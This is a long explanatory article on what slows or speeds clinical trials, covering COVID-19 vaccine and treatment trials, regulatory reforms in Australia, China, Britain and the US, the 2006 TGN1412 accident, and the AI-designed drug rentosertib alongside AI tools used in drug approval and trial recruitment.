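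| 30 November–18 December | 18 | FDA authorizes the vaccine | Approval |

Design took less than 1% of the total time. The two intervals that ended in an FDA decision took about 8%, and the three spent mainly on testing in people took three-quarters.

The two-day design time leaves out earlier work. NIH scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew how to hold the spike protein in a useful shape. Because they had that knowledge by January 2020, faster design could have saved at most two days from that point.

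Observation took up only part of the 133 days before phase 3. Volunteers received their second dose 28 days after the first, and researchers wanted to measure their antibodies about two weeks later, so each group needed at least six weeks. During the rest of the period, Moderna tried different doses, expanded production and prepared to recruit 30,000 people. More staff or better planning could have shortened some of this work.

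In its phase 3 trial, Moderna counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose, so even the first volunteers, injected on 27 July, couldn't add to the main result before 7 September. The company then had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus in their ordinary lives. It had planned its first analysis for when 53 had fallen ill, but American infections rose so quickly in the autumn that the analysis included 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. If the virus had spread more slowly, the trial would have taken longer, however quickly anyone worked.

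The FDA also wanted at least half of the volunteers to have two months of safety follow-up after their last dose. Faster analysis couldn't have shortened that wait, though the FDA could have chosen a shorter one. Amodei thinks the vaccines could have been approved in about two months.

Faster review at the end would have saved little time. The UK's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), reviewed vaccine data in instalments as companies produced them. It authorized another mRNA vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, nine days before the FDA did.

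Most of the time saved, compared with the usual 10 to 20 years, came from earlier research and from overlapping stages that companies normally complete one at a time. Moderna, for example, ran some animal tests alongside the first human trial. It could justify this partly because it had already given people other vaccines made in the same way. Governments paid for research and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so companies didn't have to wait for one result before risking money on the next stage. The phase 3 trials for the vaccines used in Britain still had between about 20,000 and 43,000 volunteers each, according to counsel at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

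### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Researchers can avoid the wait for natural infections by running a human challenge trial. They give volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo, deliberately expose them all to the virus and compare how many in each group become infected. Since everyone is exposed, a hundred or so volunteers might be enough. In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Peter Smith and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch proposed replacing phase 3 with a challenge trial, while still giving the vaccine to a larger group to check its safety.

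If researchers had been ready to run a challenge trial on the day Moderna's phase 3 began, they could have exposed the first volunteers in early September and had a result by the end of the month, about seven weeks before the phase 3 result. Approval wouldn't have come a full seven weeks sooner, because two months of safety follow-up would have lasted until late October even if thousands of people had been vaccinated in the first week. Starting the challenge trial before July could have saved more time.

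But nobody was ready to run a COVID-19 challenge study, because researchers first had to manufacture a pure supply of the virus, find a dose that would infect people without making them very ill, and prepare rooms where they could isolate the volunteers. Britain approved the world's first such study in February 2021, after a specialist ethics committee had reviewed it, according to the Health Research Authority. By then Britain had been vaccinating people for two months. Researchers gave the virus to 36 healthy adults under 30 to find a suitable dose, and did not test a vaccine. About half of the volunteers became infected and none became seriously ill.

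Supporters of challenge trials argued that COVID-19 rarely killed healthy people in their twenties, and compared the risk to that of donating a kidney, which the law allows people to do to help someone else. Thousands of people were dying every day, and tens of thousands had volunteered. Opponents answered that doctors had no reliable way to rescue a volunteer who became severely ill. Nobody knew the long-term effects of infection either, so volunteers couldn't know what they were agreeing to. A death might also have damaged public trust in vaccines.

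Some ethicists instead doubted the benefit of infecting people in trials. They argued that a vaccine that protected 25-year-olds might not protect 80-year-olds, who needed it most, and that the preparations might take so long that an ordinary trial would finish first. Ordinary trials did finish first in 2020. The objection about timing would be weaker in the next pandemic if researchers prepared the facilities and methods in advance, but the ethical objection to infecting people with a poorly understood disease would be as strong as before.

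### How fast ethics committees worked

The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics committees in England, opened a fast track for COVID-19 studies in March 2020, which cut the average time to approval from 62 days to 5. The authority reviewed studies the chief medical officer considered urgent, about a tenth of the total, in less than 24 hours, according to its *Fast-track review service helps COVID-19 research deliver results quickly* (2020). The BMJ reported that approval times at the MHRA, which also has to authorize drug trials, fell from around 60–90 days to 6–10. Oxford's vaccine team applied to the MHRA on 18 March and received approval on 26 March, according to Specialist Pharmacy Service's *MHRA approves COVID-19 vaccine trial in 7 working days*.

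Researchers normally need a specialist advisory group's support to use confidential patient information without consent. The Health Research Authority's *COVID-19 research* explains that the British authorities also temporarily waived this requirement for fast-track studies, although the group still gave advice and an ethics committee still reviewed each study.

*Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* compared 28 COVID-19 studies with 443 ordinary studies from a year earlier. The median time from complete submission to decision was 10.5 days for the COVID-19 studies and 98 days for the ordinary ones. The committees' own share of that time was 8 days for the COVID-19 studies and 50 for the ordinary ones. Researchers accounted for roughly half of the ordinary wait, so they must also have answered questions much faster for the COVID-19 studies. The committees rejected two of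 the COVID-19 studies and none of the ordinary ones, which is some evidence that they still reviewed pandemic research critically.

Committees elsewhere found it harder to stay fast. *Challenges During Review of COVID-19 Research Proposals* reports that a first review at Ain Shams University in Cairo took one to seven days instead of at least a month. The committee members were giving all their time to pandemic work, and the total review time later rose from a week to as much as a month. *A scoping review of ethics review processes during public health emergencies* reports that Kenyan committees worked faster than before the pandemic but generally missed their own targets.

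### What the speed cost

Fast approval let bad trials start as quickly as good ones. Researchers registered more than a hundred trials of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that RECOVERY found didn't reduce deaths. Many were too small to give a clear answer. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA examined COVID-19 drug trials in progress around the world and found that only about 5% of the treatment groups belonged to trials that were both randomized and large enough to be informative. Each small trial also enrolled patients who could have joined a larger one.

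Britain avoided much of this by choosing which trials its hospitals would support. Horby, defending his own trial's approach, calls research in much of the rest of the world "chaotic and wasteful", and the use of plasma from recovered patients is a strong example. American doctors gave it to more than 100,000 people outside a randomized trial, which left its benefit uncertain. RECOVERY randomized 11,558 patients and found that it didn't help. To prevent this kind of waste, somebody has to compare trials and refuse some of them, because reviewing each one separately can't rule out a small trial that is ethical on its own.

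Speeding up COVID-19 research also delayed other studies. Chris Whitty, then England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry that Britain had turned all its trial capacity over to COVID-19 and that it took years to restart the other trials, as reported in The Independent's *‘Volunteer spirit’ drove Covid vaccination campaign success, says Whitty*. Some research on the pandemic was delayed too. *Carrying Out Rapid Qualitative Research During a Pandemic* describes a survey that started significantly late because of new rules on which studies committees should review first. At a committee in Kyrgyzstan, the median time for expedited reviews fell from 15.5 working days to 9.5, while the median for regular reviews rose from 9.5 to 11, according to *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*.

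### Better procedure or a place at the front

A health system can't give every study the priority RECOVERY had, because moving one study ahead makes the others wait longer. Much of the speed in 2020 came from this kind of priority. The Health Research Authority says that a 30% fall in applications for other research freed some of its capacity, and that unpaid committee members joined extra meetings at very short notice. At Oxford, three developers built RECOVERY's main computer systems in 72 hours because they and their colleagues had stopped all other work. Juszczak said at the time that working around the clock "isn't sustainable long-term".

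Most trials also lack the conditions that made COVID-19 trials quick to run. *Additional consensus recommendations for conducting complex innovative trials of oncology agents* lists four that are not typical of cancer research: a sudden, very large supply of patients, staff moved from other work, mostly familiar drugs, and outcomes that doctors could measure after 28 days. A cancer trial that must follow patients for five years would gain much less from opening in nine days.

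Other changes that sped up trials didn't depend on priority, so they can benefit every trial at once. A three-page leaflet needs no more reviewers than a long one, and probably fewer. Any hospital that can link its records to a trial can stop copying the same information by hand, and two hospitals can use the same standard contract without slowing each other down.

A pilot that began in January 2021 gives the best measure of what better procedure can do in ordinary times. The Health Research Authority and its counterparts in the rest of the UK offered faster ethics review to some trials unrelated to COVID-19, namely early-stage and international ones. The median review time fell from 28 days to 14. Review of pandemic studies sped up much more, by a factor of twelve, though the two figures may not cover the same steps. Some of the pilot's improvement may also have come from giving these trials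 priority rather than from better procedure, since most research wasn't eligible. The Health Research Authority kept the fast track after the pilot.

Less of the infrastructure for running trials survived. Horby says that British funders effectively stood down the research platforms they had built and took back the unspent money, even though he and his colleagues had asked to spend RECOVERY's share on studying influenza, which they considered the most likely cause of the next pandemic. RECOVERY trial staff now test treatments for flu and pneumonia with money from Flu Lab, an outside funder. By 2026 they had recruited just over 3,500 patients to that work, compared with 10,000 in two months in the spring of 2020. In his 2024 statement, Horby again recommended that Britain find out why its trials were slow to start.

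## Countries that changed their rules to start trials sooner

Some governments have tried to speed up trials by changing their rules outside an emergency. Australia did so in 1991, China has done so several times since 2015, and Britain's new trial regulations took effect in April 2026. American officials now describe Australia and China as rivals that start early trials sooner, and in June 2026 they announced reforms too.

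### Australia's notification scheme

In Australia, a company can usually test a new drug in people without the drug regulator first reading its data. Under the Clinical Trial Notification scheme, the sponsor sends the protocol, the laboratory and animal results and the consent form to a human research ethics committee. The committee decides whether the trial is ethical and whether the drug is safe enough to try. In the US, judging safety is mainly the FDA's job. Once the hospital or clinic has agreed to host the trial, the sponsor notifies the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), through an online form and pays a fee, and the trial can begin. The sponsor must report serious unexpected reactions, and the TGA can demand documents or stop the trial.

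For some of the riskiest treatments, the TGA has to review the data and approve the trial before it starts. A gene therapy may also need a licence from a separate gene technology regulator, so the team with the liver treatment might wait longer to start than a company testing an ordinary pill.

HHS says Australian trials can begin fewer than 70 days after the sponsor submits a final protocol, but it also says hospitals take 6 to 12 weeks (42 to 84 days) to get ready. The 70-day figure comes from a white paper, apparently from 2016, by Novotech, a company paid to run sponsors' trials, which gives it a reason to advertise Australia's speed. *The Race For Clinical Trials*, a law firm's note published by Mondaq, says dosing can begin within five to six weeks. Both starting times are what a sponsor can achieve, not averages for all Australian trials.

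When a sponsor can start a trial without the regulator's prior review, it probably saves more time by avoiding the preparation than by avoiding the review itself, because it has less reason to run studies that nobody has requested. It still needs an ethics committee's approval, and a good committee will want to see animal results before it lets anyone take the drug.

Australia offers companies a financial incentive as well as speed. Mondaq mentions a 43.5% tax rebate on research spending, which would return 870,000 of the 2 million Australian dollars spent on a trial. A small company might go there for the rebate even if its trial started no sooner than it would elsewhere.

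### China's reforms

In 2015, China's drug regulator had a backlog of about 20,000 applications. It hired more reviewers and ordered companies to check the data behind more than 1,600 pending applications, and the companies withdrew most of them. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023; VoxChina article of the same title) grouped drugs into categories and measured how far approval times in each category fell between 2012–2014 and 2015–2017. Both applications to start trials and the trials themselves surged in the categories where approval had sped up, but the drugs were not much more novel than before.

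China then gave its regulator 60 working days to object to a proposed trial. If the regulator raises no objection in that time, the company may start. The United States has a similar rule, with a limit of 30 calendar days. *China Pharma* dates the Chinese rule to 2018, while CCFDIE's *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025), an official explanation of the latest reform, dates it to 2019. Reviews have since averaged about 50 working days, or ten weeks.

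In July 2024 China's drug regulator began testing a 30-working-day review in Beijing and Shanghai, and in September 2025 it extended the review to the whole country. To qualify, a new drug must be a national priority, appear on an official list of treatments for children or rare diseases, or be part of a program that tests it in several countries at once. The regulator was still drawing up its criteria for traditional Chinese medicines. According to Covington's *China Proposes to Expand 30-Day Review Pathway for Innovative Drug Trials* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft rules, a review that runs into technical difficulties goes back to the 60-day limit.

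China's fast route gives the regulator 30 working days, or six weeks, for its review, which is longer than the FDA gets for any drug. If Chinese trials start sooner, the reason must be something other than the length of this review.

China's draft rules required companies to get hospitals to approve the project and to start ethics review before applying to the regulator. Companies on the fast route also have to promise to start the trial within 12 weeks, meaning that the first Chinese patient has signed a consent form. HHS says the 12 weeks run from the day the company applies, but they run from approval according to both the regulator's own application form (NMPA, 2025) and Covington. A company could therefore take 18 weeks from application to first patient and still keep its promise. HHS also describes the promise as a requirement for Chinese applicants in general, although companies that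 choose the 60-day route don't have to make it.

China's share of the world's trials has grown greatly since 2010. *From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) reports that the share was under 8% that year and that by 2020 China was registering more trials a year than the US. HHS puts the share at 39% in 2024, with more than 7,100 trials, but says China overtook the US only that year. The two sources probably counted trials from different registers. HHS also says China overtook the US in phase 1 trials, the first and smallest kind, in 2021.

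Faster approval is only one possible cause of the growth in China's clinical trials. VoxChina's *From Free Rider to Innovator* reports that China's trial numbers diverged from the American trend in 2016–2017, just after both the approval reform and a change in health insurance. In 2016 the national insurance program began covering expensive new drugs in return for price cuts, which gave companies a far larger market. Barwick and colleagues attribute 43% of the growth in cancer trials to the insurance reform and 24% to scientific knowledge and returning talent. They find that other government policies played a minor role.

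The two reforms came too close together for their dates to show which mattered more. Jia and colleagues' comparison of drug categories is better evidence that approval times made a difference, but it doesn't show how much of the national growth came from faster approval. Perhaps the insurance reform gave companies a reason to run more trials and faster approval let them do it. Either way, a country that copied only China's review times shouldn't expect the same growth.

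Chinese companies account for 88% of the increase in trials after 2015, according to SCCEI, a Stanford research center that summarized the study. Most of the new trials were therefore not moved from America.

### Trials started by Chinese doctors

Chinese hospitals can also test some treatments without applying to the drug regulator. In an investigator-initiated trial, a hospital doctor designs and leads the study, and the National Health Commission, the health ministry, oversees it. Companies use these trials to get early results for cell and gene therapies. Zhang says in *How to navigate a cell or gene therapy through China's two-tier regulatory system* that an ethics committee reviews these trials, but that the requirements for ethics review and manufacturing vary between provinces. Zhang works for Parexel, a company that runs trials for drugmakers. HHS doesn't mention the ethics committee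 when it says a drug can enter human testing this way "if a researcher has an interest and funding".

The main worry about oversight is that patients' protection can vary by province. HHS concedes that the flexibility comes with "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control".

China's new national rules for investigator-initiated trials took effect on 1 May 2026. They set common standards for these trials and tighten oversight while opening the route to other kinds of treatment (Sami, *China's new IIT rules expected to wipe out 'gray market'*, 2026). They also let hospitals charge patients for therapies (BioCentury, *New rules add rigor while fueling China's gene and cell therapy engine*, 2026). This gives a hospital a financial interest in treatments that its own ethics committee may be reviewing, so the committee's independence will matter more.

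A fast trial in China may also have to be repeated elsewhere. *China Pharma* reports that in 2022 the FDA rejected sintilimab, a lung cancer drug, because its main trials had taken place only in China and the agency doubted that the results would hold for American patients. Those were the large trials used to decide whether a drug can go on sale, but data from early foreign trials can generally support a later application to the FDA.

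### Nine months or two years

The most quoted comparison comes from Mikhail, the FDA official, who wrote in August 2026 that phase 1 trials "may take up to two years to complete" in the US and take nine months in China. He gave no source, and he compared a slow American trial with what sounds like a typical Chinese one.

Others have changed the claim in repeating it. Mondaq's *FDA Opens Applications For New Pilot To Shorten Drug Approval Times* says American trials can take two years to *initiate*, rather than complete, which would put the whole delay before the first patient. Faster approval does not shorten the work of completing a trial, which includes recruiting volunteers, gradually raising the dose and watching for side effects.

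Faster recruitment alone could account for the gap between nine months and two years, a factor of 2.7. According to Mondaq, the FDA said in a webinar that Chinese hospitals can enroll patients two to three times faster than American ones, because more of their patients have not yet had other treatments. If recruitment takes up most of a trial, a country could copy all of China's approval rules and still have much of the gap.

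Independent data on the length of phase 1 trials in the two countries would settle this, but neither Mikhail nor HHS cites any. HHS says, citing sources that include the consulting firm McKinsey, that Chinese companies get from early discovery to an application for a first trial 50% to 70% faster than companies elsewhere. That stage comes before phase 1 and is mostly laboratory work, manufacturing and animal testing. For large cancer trials, the figures from Friends of Cancer Research show the US ahead in opening the first hospital but behind in opening the rest.

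### Britain's 150-day target

Britain has tried to speed up the regulator, the ethics committee and the hospital together. In April 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to cut trial set-up time to 150 days by March 2026, from more than 250 days in 2022, the latest figure he had.

Since 2022, sponsors of drug trials in the UK have sent a single application to the medicines regulator (MHRA) and an ethics committee, and received a single decision. Regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026 made this combined review part of the law. They give the reviewers 30 days for a first response and 10 more after the applicant answers their questions. Some lower-risk trials, mostly of drugs that doctors already know well, can go ahead after the sponsor notifies the MHRA. Australia allows notification even for first trials in people, when much less is known about the drug.

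The UK's National Health Service has tried to speed up trial budgeting, which takes a long time in the US. One hospital reviews the costs of a commercial trial, and the others accept its figures. The US government could not easily impose this, because American hospitals are separate businesses.

The regulations came into force a month after the target date, so they can't explain any improvement Britain had made by then. A legal deadline doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Applications had queued up despite existing time limits, and by 2023 so many were overdue that the MHRA moved staff from other work to clear them. Clearing a backlog makes later figures look better whether or not the procedure has improved, so comparisons with 2022 call for caution.

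### The American response

HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer on 22 June 2026. The same day, the FDA opened a contact center and new web pages to tell companies what a first trial requires (FDA, 2026). These changes needed no new law or regulation and could discourage companies from preparing unneeded data.

The main experiment is the Expedited IND Pilot. A company works with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a contract research firm, which advises it on the animal studies, the manufacturing and the trial plan. FDA reviews each part of the application as the company finishes it, whereas it normally reviews everything together after the company has filed. The 30-day review remains, but FDA hopes to settle most problems before it starts. The pilot is meant to shorten the period from the first preparatory studies to the first volunteer, and FDA (2026) says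 the pilot will also test whether the partnership can speed up what happens after the agency lets a trial proceed.

FDA expects to choose eight to ten pairs by 18 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*. It will judge applicants against one another and favor commercial drugs not yet tested in people. The companies it picks will probably be better prepared than most, as the investigators in Wisconsin's real-time IRB pilot were, and they will get more of the reviewers' attention. So if they finish early, it will be hard to tell how much the procedure helped. Eight to ten drugs are also too few to show whether the pilot makes trials more or less safe.

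Schell complains in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* that it is hard to keep track of which American initiatives are laws, which are pilots and which are research projects. Most have not yet affected ordinary trials.

| Measure | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| FDA contact center and web pages for first trials | In use since June |
| Sending trial data to FDA in real time | Two trial studies, with AstraZeneca and Amgen |
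| Expedited IND Pilot | Open to applications until 30 October |
| Replacing "animal" with "nonclinical" in FDA's rules on drug testing | Takes effect 4 February 2027 unless serious objections lead FDA to withdraw it |
| One IRB for each multisite trial that FDA regulates | FDA is considering it |
| SURPASS research program | Announced 30 September; seeking proposals |
| Clinical Trial Modernization Act, to reduce patients' costs | Referred to a Senate committee |

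National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) explains that changing "animal" to "nonclinical" removes language implying that only animal tests count. The change doesn't require companies to do fewer animal tests.

The single-IRB rule would extend the existing federal requirement to company-funded research, so it could affect many more trials. HHS argues that patients gain nothing when dozens of hospitals review the same document. But as with federally funded studies, the rule may save more labor than time.

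In the more ambitious SURPASS project, ARPA-H will support teams for five years while they take real drugs through new kinds of trial. According to Owens (2026), in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*, the teams aim to analyze results as they arrive, automate routine work, and run "phaseless" trials, which continue from the first doses to tests of effectiveness without stopping between phases. A related project will use AI to help prepare hospitals that have never run a trial.

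Daria Fedyukina, who manages SURPASS, told Owens that it was hard to put a number on the savings, but saw no reason not to aim to cut the cost of developing a drug tenfold and the time by at least half. These are goals for a program that has not yet chosen its teams. Running phases together could save time because companies now often stop between phases to analyze the data, write a new protocol and add new hospitals to the trial.

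### What went wrong in London in 2006

Governments most want to speed up first trials in people, which are also the trials where reviewers know least about the drug. On 13 March 2006, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, eight healthy men took part in the first trial of TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate the immune system's T cells. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. Staff gave the injections about ten minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes the six men had headaches, fever and severe pain, and their organs then began to fail as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals. All six survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

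The British regulator and an ethics committee had both approved the trial. The dose seemed cautious because it was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Scientists later found that the monkeys' T cells lacked the drug's target at a stage when human T cells carry it, so tests in monkeys could not have revealed the danger. Longer tests in the same animals would probably not have revealed it either.

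An expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff recommended new precautions, and European guidance that took effect in September 2007 took much the same approach. Companies testing high-risk drugs should consider starting from the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people, instead of working down from the highest dose that seemed safe in animals, as they had before. They should also wait between dosing the first volunteer and the next. The MHRA began seeking outside experts' advice before approving such trials. Researchers in Russia later gave volunteers the same antibody at a starting dose about a thousand times lower, without a repeat of the disaster.

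Waiting between volunteers adds little time. If the London team had left a full day after each injection, dosing six men would have taken five extra days, and even a two-hour pause after the first would probably have spared the other five. Getting outside advice takes longer, but it applies to only a few drugs.

Britain's regulator read the TGN1412 data before the trial and missed the danger, so advance review by a regulator doesn't guarantee safety. But Britain concluded that such drugs need more expert scrutiny, and under Australia's scheme the ethics committee has to provide it. A committee might protect volunteers as well as a regulator would if it has a good toxicologist and the power to insist on a lower dose, but without that expertise it might approve a dangerous dose in three weeks.

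Australia's safety record can't easily settle the question, because such disasters are rare. If a country ran 300 first trials without one, the true risk could still be as high as about one in a hundred (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The new precautions didn't end the danger either. In January 2016 a volunteer died in a French trial that gave men repeated doses of a drug for pain and other conditions. After he went to hospital, staff gave the next day's doses to others in his group. European regulators revised their guidance again in 2017, adding more detail on repeated doses and when to stop.

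### From proposal to effect

| Change | First proposed or tested | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expedited IND Pilot | June 2026 | Applications opened September 2026 | 3 months |
| China's 30-working-day review | July 2024 | September 2025 nationwide | 14 months |
| European guidance after TGN1412 | March 2006, date of the accident | September 2007 | 18 months |
| Britain's new trial regulations | January 2022 | April 2026 | 51 months |
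| FDA's single-IRB rule | September 2022 | Not yet | 4 years so far |

The pilot was quick to set up because it is voluntary, covers at most ten drugs and does not change FDA's legal standards. Mandatory changes have taken longer. Britain consulted the public in early 2022, published its response a year later and passed the regulations in April 2025, then gave hospitals and companies another year to prepare.

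China moved faster with its 30-day review, issuing the final version less than two months after the public comment period closed on 16 July 2025. But it had already tested the idea in two cities, and its earlier 60-day rule came three or four years after the 2015 reforms began.

The slowest change has been the US single-IRB rule. In December 2016 Congress told HHS to bring FDA's rules on human research into line with those for federally funded studies. FDA proposed the rule almost six years later, and in 2026 HHS still described the agency as "considering rulemaking".

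## An AI-designed drug in trials, and AI inside the approval process

Companies had already begun testing AI-designed drugs under existing rules while governments were revising them. Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), is one of the furthest along. IPF gradually scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about three to four years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Rentosertib's development timeline shows which stages AI has shortened so far. Drug companies, hospitals and regulators have also begun to use AI in the approval process, but there is much less evidence about how much time this saves.

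### Choosing the target and designing the molecule

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the early work. Insilico's software ranked possible targets by combining data from patients' tissue with published papers, grant applications and trial records. To test the method, the company trained it on material published before a cutoff date and checked whether it predicted the targets drugmakers took up afterward. For fibrosis, the software ranked TNIK highest, a signaling protein that nobody had studied as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF).

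Thirty generative models then proposed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising. The first ones bound well, but liver enzymes broke them down too fast and they barely dissolved in water. Another round of design and testing fixed both problems. The company took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to selecting a "preclinical candidate", the molecule it would put through the safety studies required before a human trial.

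Those 18 months therefore include laboratory work as well as computing. AI can shorten the laboratory work by reducing the number of molecules chemists have to make. For a later obesity drug, Insilico Medicine made and tested fewer than 200 molecules and had a candidate in 14 months, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

### Which intervals became shorter

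In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published widely used estimates of how long each stage of drug development takes. The table compares their estimates with rentosertib's dates. The stages don't match exactly, so differences of a few months mean little.

| Interval | Rentosertib | Ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| Target chosen to candidate selected (about August 2019 to February 2021) | 18 months | 54 months |
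| Candidate to first human dose (to November 2021) | 9 months | 12 months |
| First human dose to first phase 2a patient (to June 2023) | 19 months | 18 months |
| First phase 2a patient to first phase 3 patient (to September 2026) | 39 months | 30 months |
| First phase 3 patient to approval | 36–48 months, expected | 48 months |
| Total | 121–133 months | 162 months |

Only the first interval is much shorter than usual. If the forecast for the last one is right, the intervals after the candidate was chosen will total 103 to 115 months, compared with 108 in an ordinary program. The forecast comes from Zuojun Xu, who leads the phase 3 trial and qualified it with "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

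In the first human trial, in Australia, volunteers received a tiny dose so researchers could see how the body handled the drug. Phase 1 trials followed in New Zealand, with 78 healthy people, and in China, each with its own ethics approval.

The phase 2a trial had 71 patients at 21 Chinese hospitals, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. Each patient took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, but the trial ran for about 14 months, from June 2023 to August 2024. Most of that time must have gone into finding patients and enrolling them one after another.

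Another 25 months passed before the first phase 3 patient took a dose. In that time Insilico published its results, sold shares to the public and obtained "breakthrough therapy" status from China's drug regulator. It is unclear how much of this gap was due to regulators, hospitals or the company's own finances. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company skipped phase 2b, a larger test of dose and effect, in China. The gap could have been longer otherwise, but any company could make the same decision about a conventionally designed drug. In the US, Insilico inactivated its own application for the pill, citing a change of research strategy, so FDA isn't to blame for the lack of an American phase 3 trial.

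Insilico Medicine announced the start of rentosertib's phase 3 trial on 7 July 2026 (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*) and the first dose on 9 September, 64 days later.

The company's other drugs also had long delays between the end of design and the first human dose. Insilico identified a drug for inflammatory bowel disease within 12 months and named it a candidate in November 2021, but the first human trial began in October 2023, almost two years later. For a cancer drug called ISM3412, the company applied to FDA in March 2024, received permission in April, and announced the first patient's dose in June 2025. The patient may have received the dose somewhat before the announcement, but FDA's review was clearly only a small part of the wait.

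China's regulator took longer to clear an inhaled version of rentosertib. Insilico applied in January 2026 and announced the clearance on 28 April (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance*, 2026). Three to four months is roughly what China's 60-working-day limit allows once holidays are included, so designing the drug with AI doesn't seem to have sped up the review.

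### How much time the design saved

In its interim results, Insilico says an ordinary program needs 4.5 years to reach a candidate. The figure presumably comes from the Eli Lilly estimate, in which three stages add up to 4.5 years. But *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's post about its trial, gives the industry average as 2.5 to 4 years, and a review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, gives it as 3 to 5.

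Rentosertib's 18 months were three years shorter than the 4.5-year baseline and one year shorter than the 2.5-year baseline. If approval comes when Xu expects, AI will have shortened the whole path from target to patient by between 8% and 23%, depending on which baseline is right. The baselines probably differ partly because some estimates include the choice of target and others begin after it.

Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that the 18-month figure is self-reported. Insilico sells the software, so it has a commercial reason to choose a slow baseline. An independent comparison would need to follow projects on similar targets, with and without the software, and count those that never produced a candidate.

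### What the phase 2a trial found

Speed matters little if the drug doesn't work, and the evidence for rentosertib is promising but weak so far. The trial split patients among three dosing schedules and a placebo, so each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, who could continue their usual IPF drugs. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium among the rare side effects.

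The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which normally falls as IPF gets worse. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group. AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo.

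The first interval excludes zero, so patients on that dose probably improved from their starting point. It is less certain whether they did better than the placebo group. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference at 119 ml, with a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to 248 ml. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the result as a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but these figures don't show that. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, and the investigators asked for longer trials in more varied patients.

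The phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. The target is 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers, with each patient treated for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over the year, so the result can't come until a year after the last patient joins.

Insilico calls this the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug produced with generative AI. The claim depends on the word "generative", because pharmaphorum's *Insilico ends 2025 with $293m Hong Kong IPO* had already reported a phase 3 success for zasocitinib, a Takeda psoriasis drug that the article described as AI-designed.

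### AI on the applicant's side

An application to start a trial includes many documents that repeat and summarize the same laboratory results. Language models are well suited to drafting them, and Insilico already sells a drafting assistant for scientific papers and related documents. But toxicity studies have to finish before a model can write them up, so drafting tools can remove only part of the 380 days that HHS counts before an IND.

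Someone also has to take responsibility for the text. In the US, the sponsor or its representative signs the IND, and a knowingly false statement in it can be a crime. The lead investigator at each hospital signs a separate commitment to conduct or supervise the trial personally. A company that drafts a 500-page application overnight still needs people to check the numbers against the original data before anyone signs it.

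AI might also help a sponsor choose hospitals. If a tool could predict which hospitals would enroll nobody in a trial, those hospitals could avoid the work of opening it. The tool would not settle the budget disputes that delay opening at the chosen hospitals.

The best evidence that AI can save time in trials comes from patient recruitment. In 2025 Ozan Unlu and colleagues at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Boston published a randomized test of a language model that screened medical records for a heart failure trial. They randomly assigned 4,476 patients who might qualify to screening by staff alone or by staff using the model. Staff using the model found 20.4% of their patients eligible, compared with 12.7% for staff working alone, and enrolled 35 patients instead of 19. The test covered one trial in one hospital system, and the enrollment numbers are small, but it measured people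 joining a trial, which is more informative than a model's score on invented records. The saving comes after approval, while a trial is recruiting.

### FDA's reviewers and Elsa

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a language-model assistant that can summarize documents, compare drug labels and write code. More than 80% of staff reportedly use it. That figure must come from the agency's own count, since only the FDA can see who logs in. It doesn't measure how much time Elsa saves, or distinguish staff who use it to shorten an email from those who use it to read a toxicity report.

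The evidence on time saved is weaker. When FDA announced its plans for AI in May 2025, it quoted an official who said the technology took minutes to do some review tasks that used to take three days. That is one person's account of certain tasks, and FDA did not publish a comparison of review times with the announcement.

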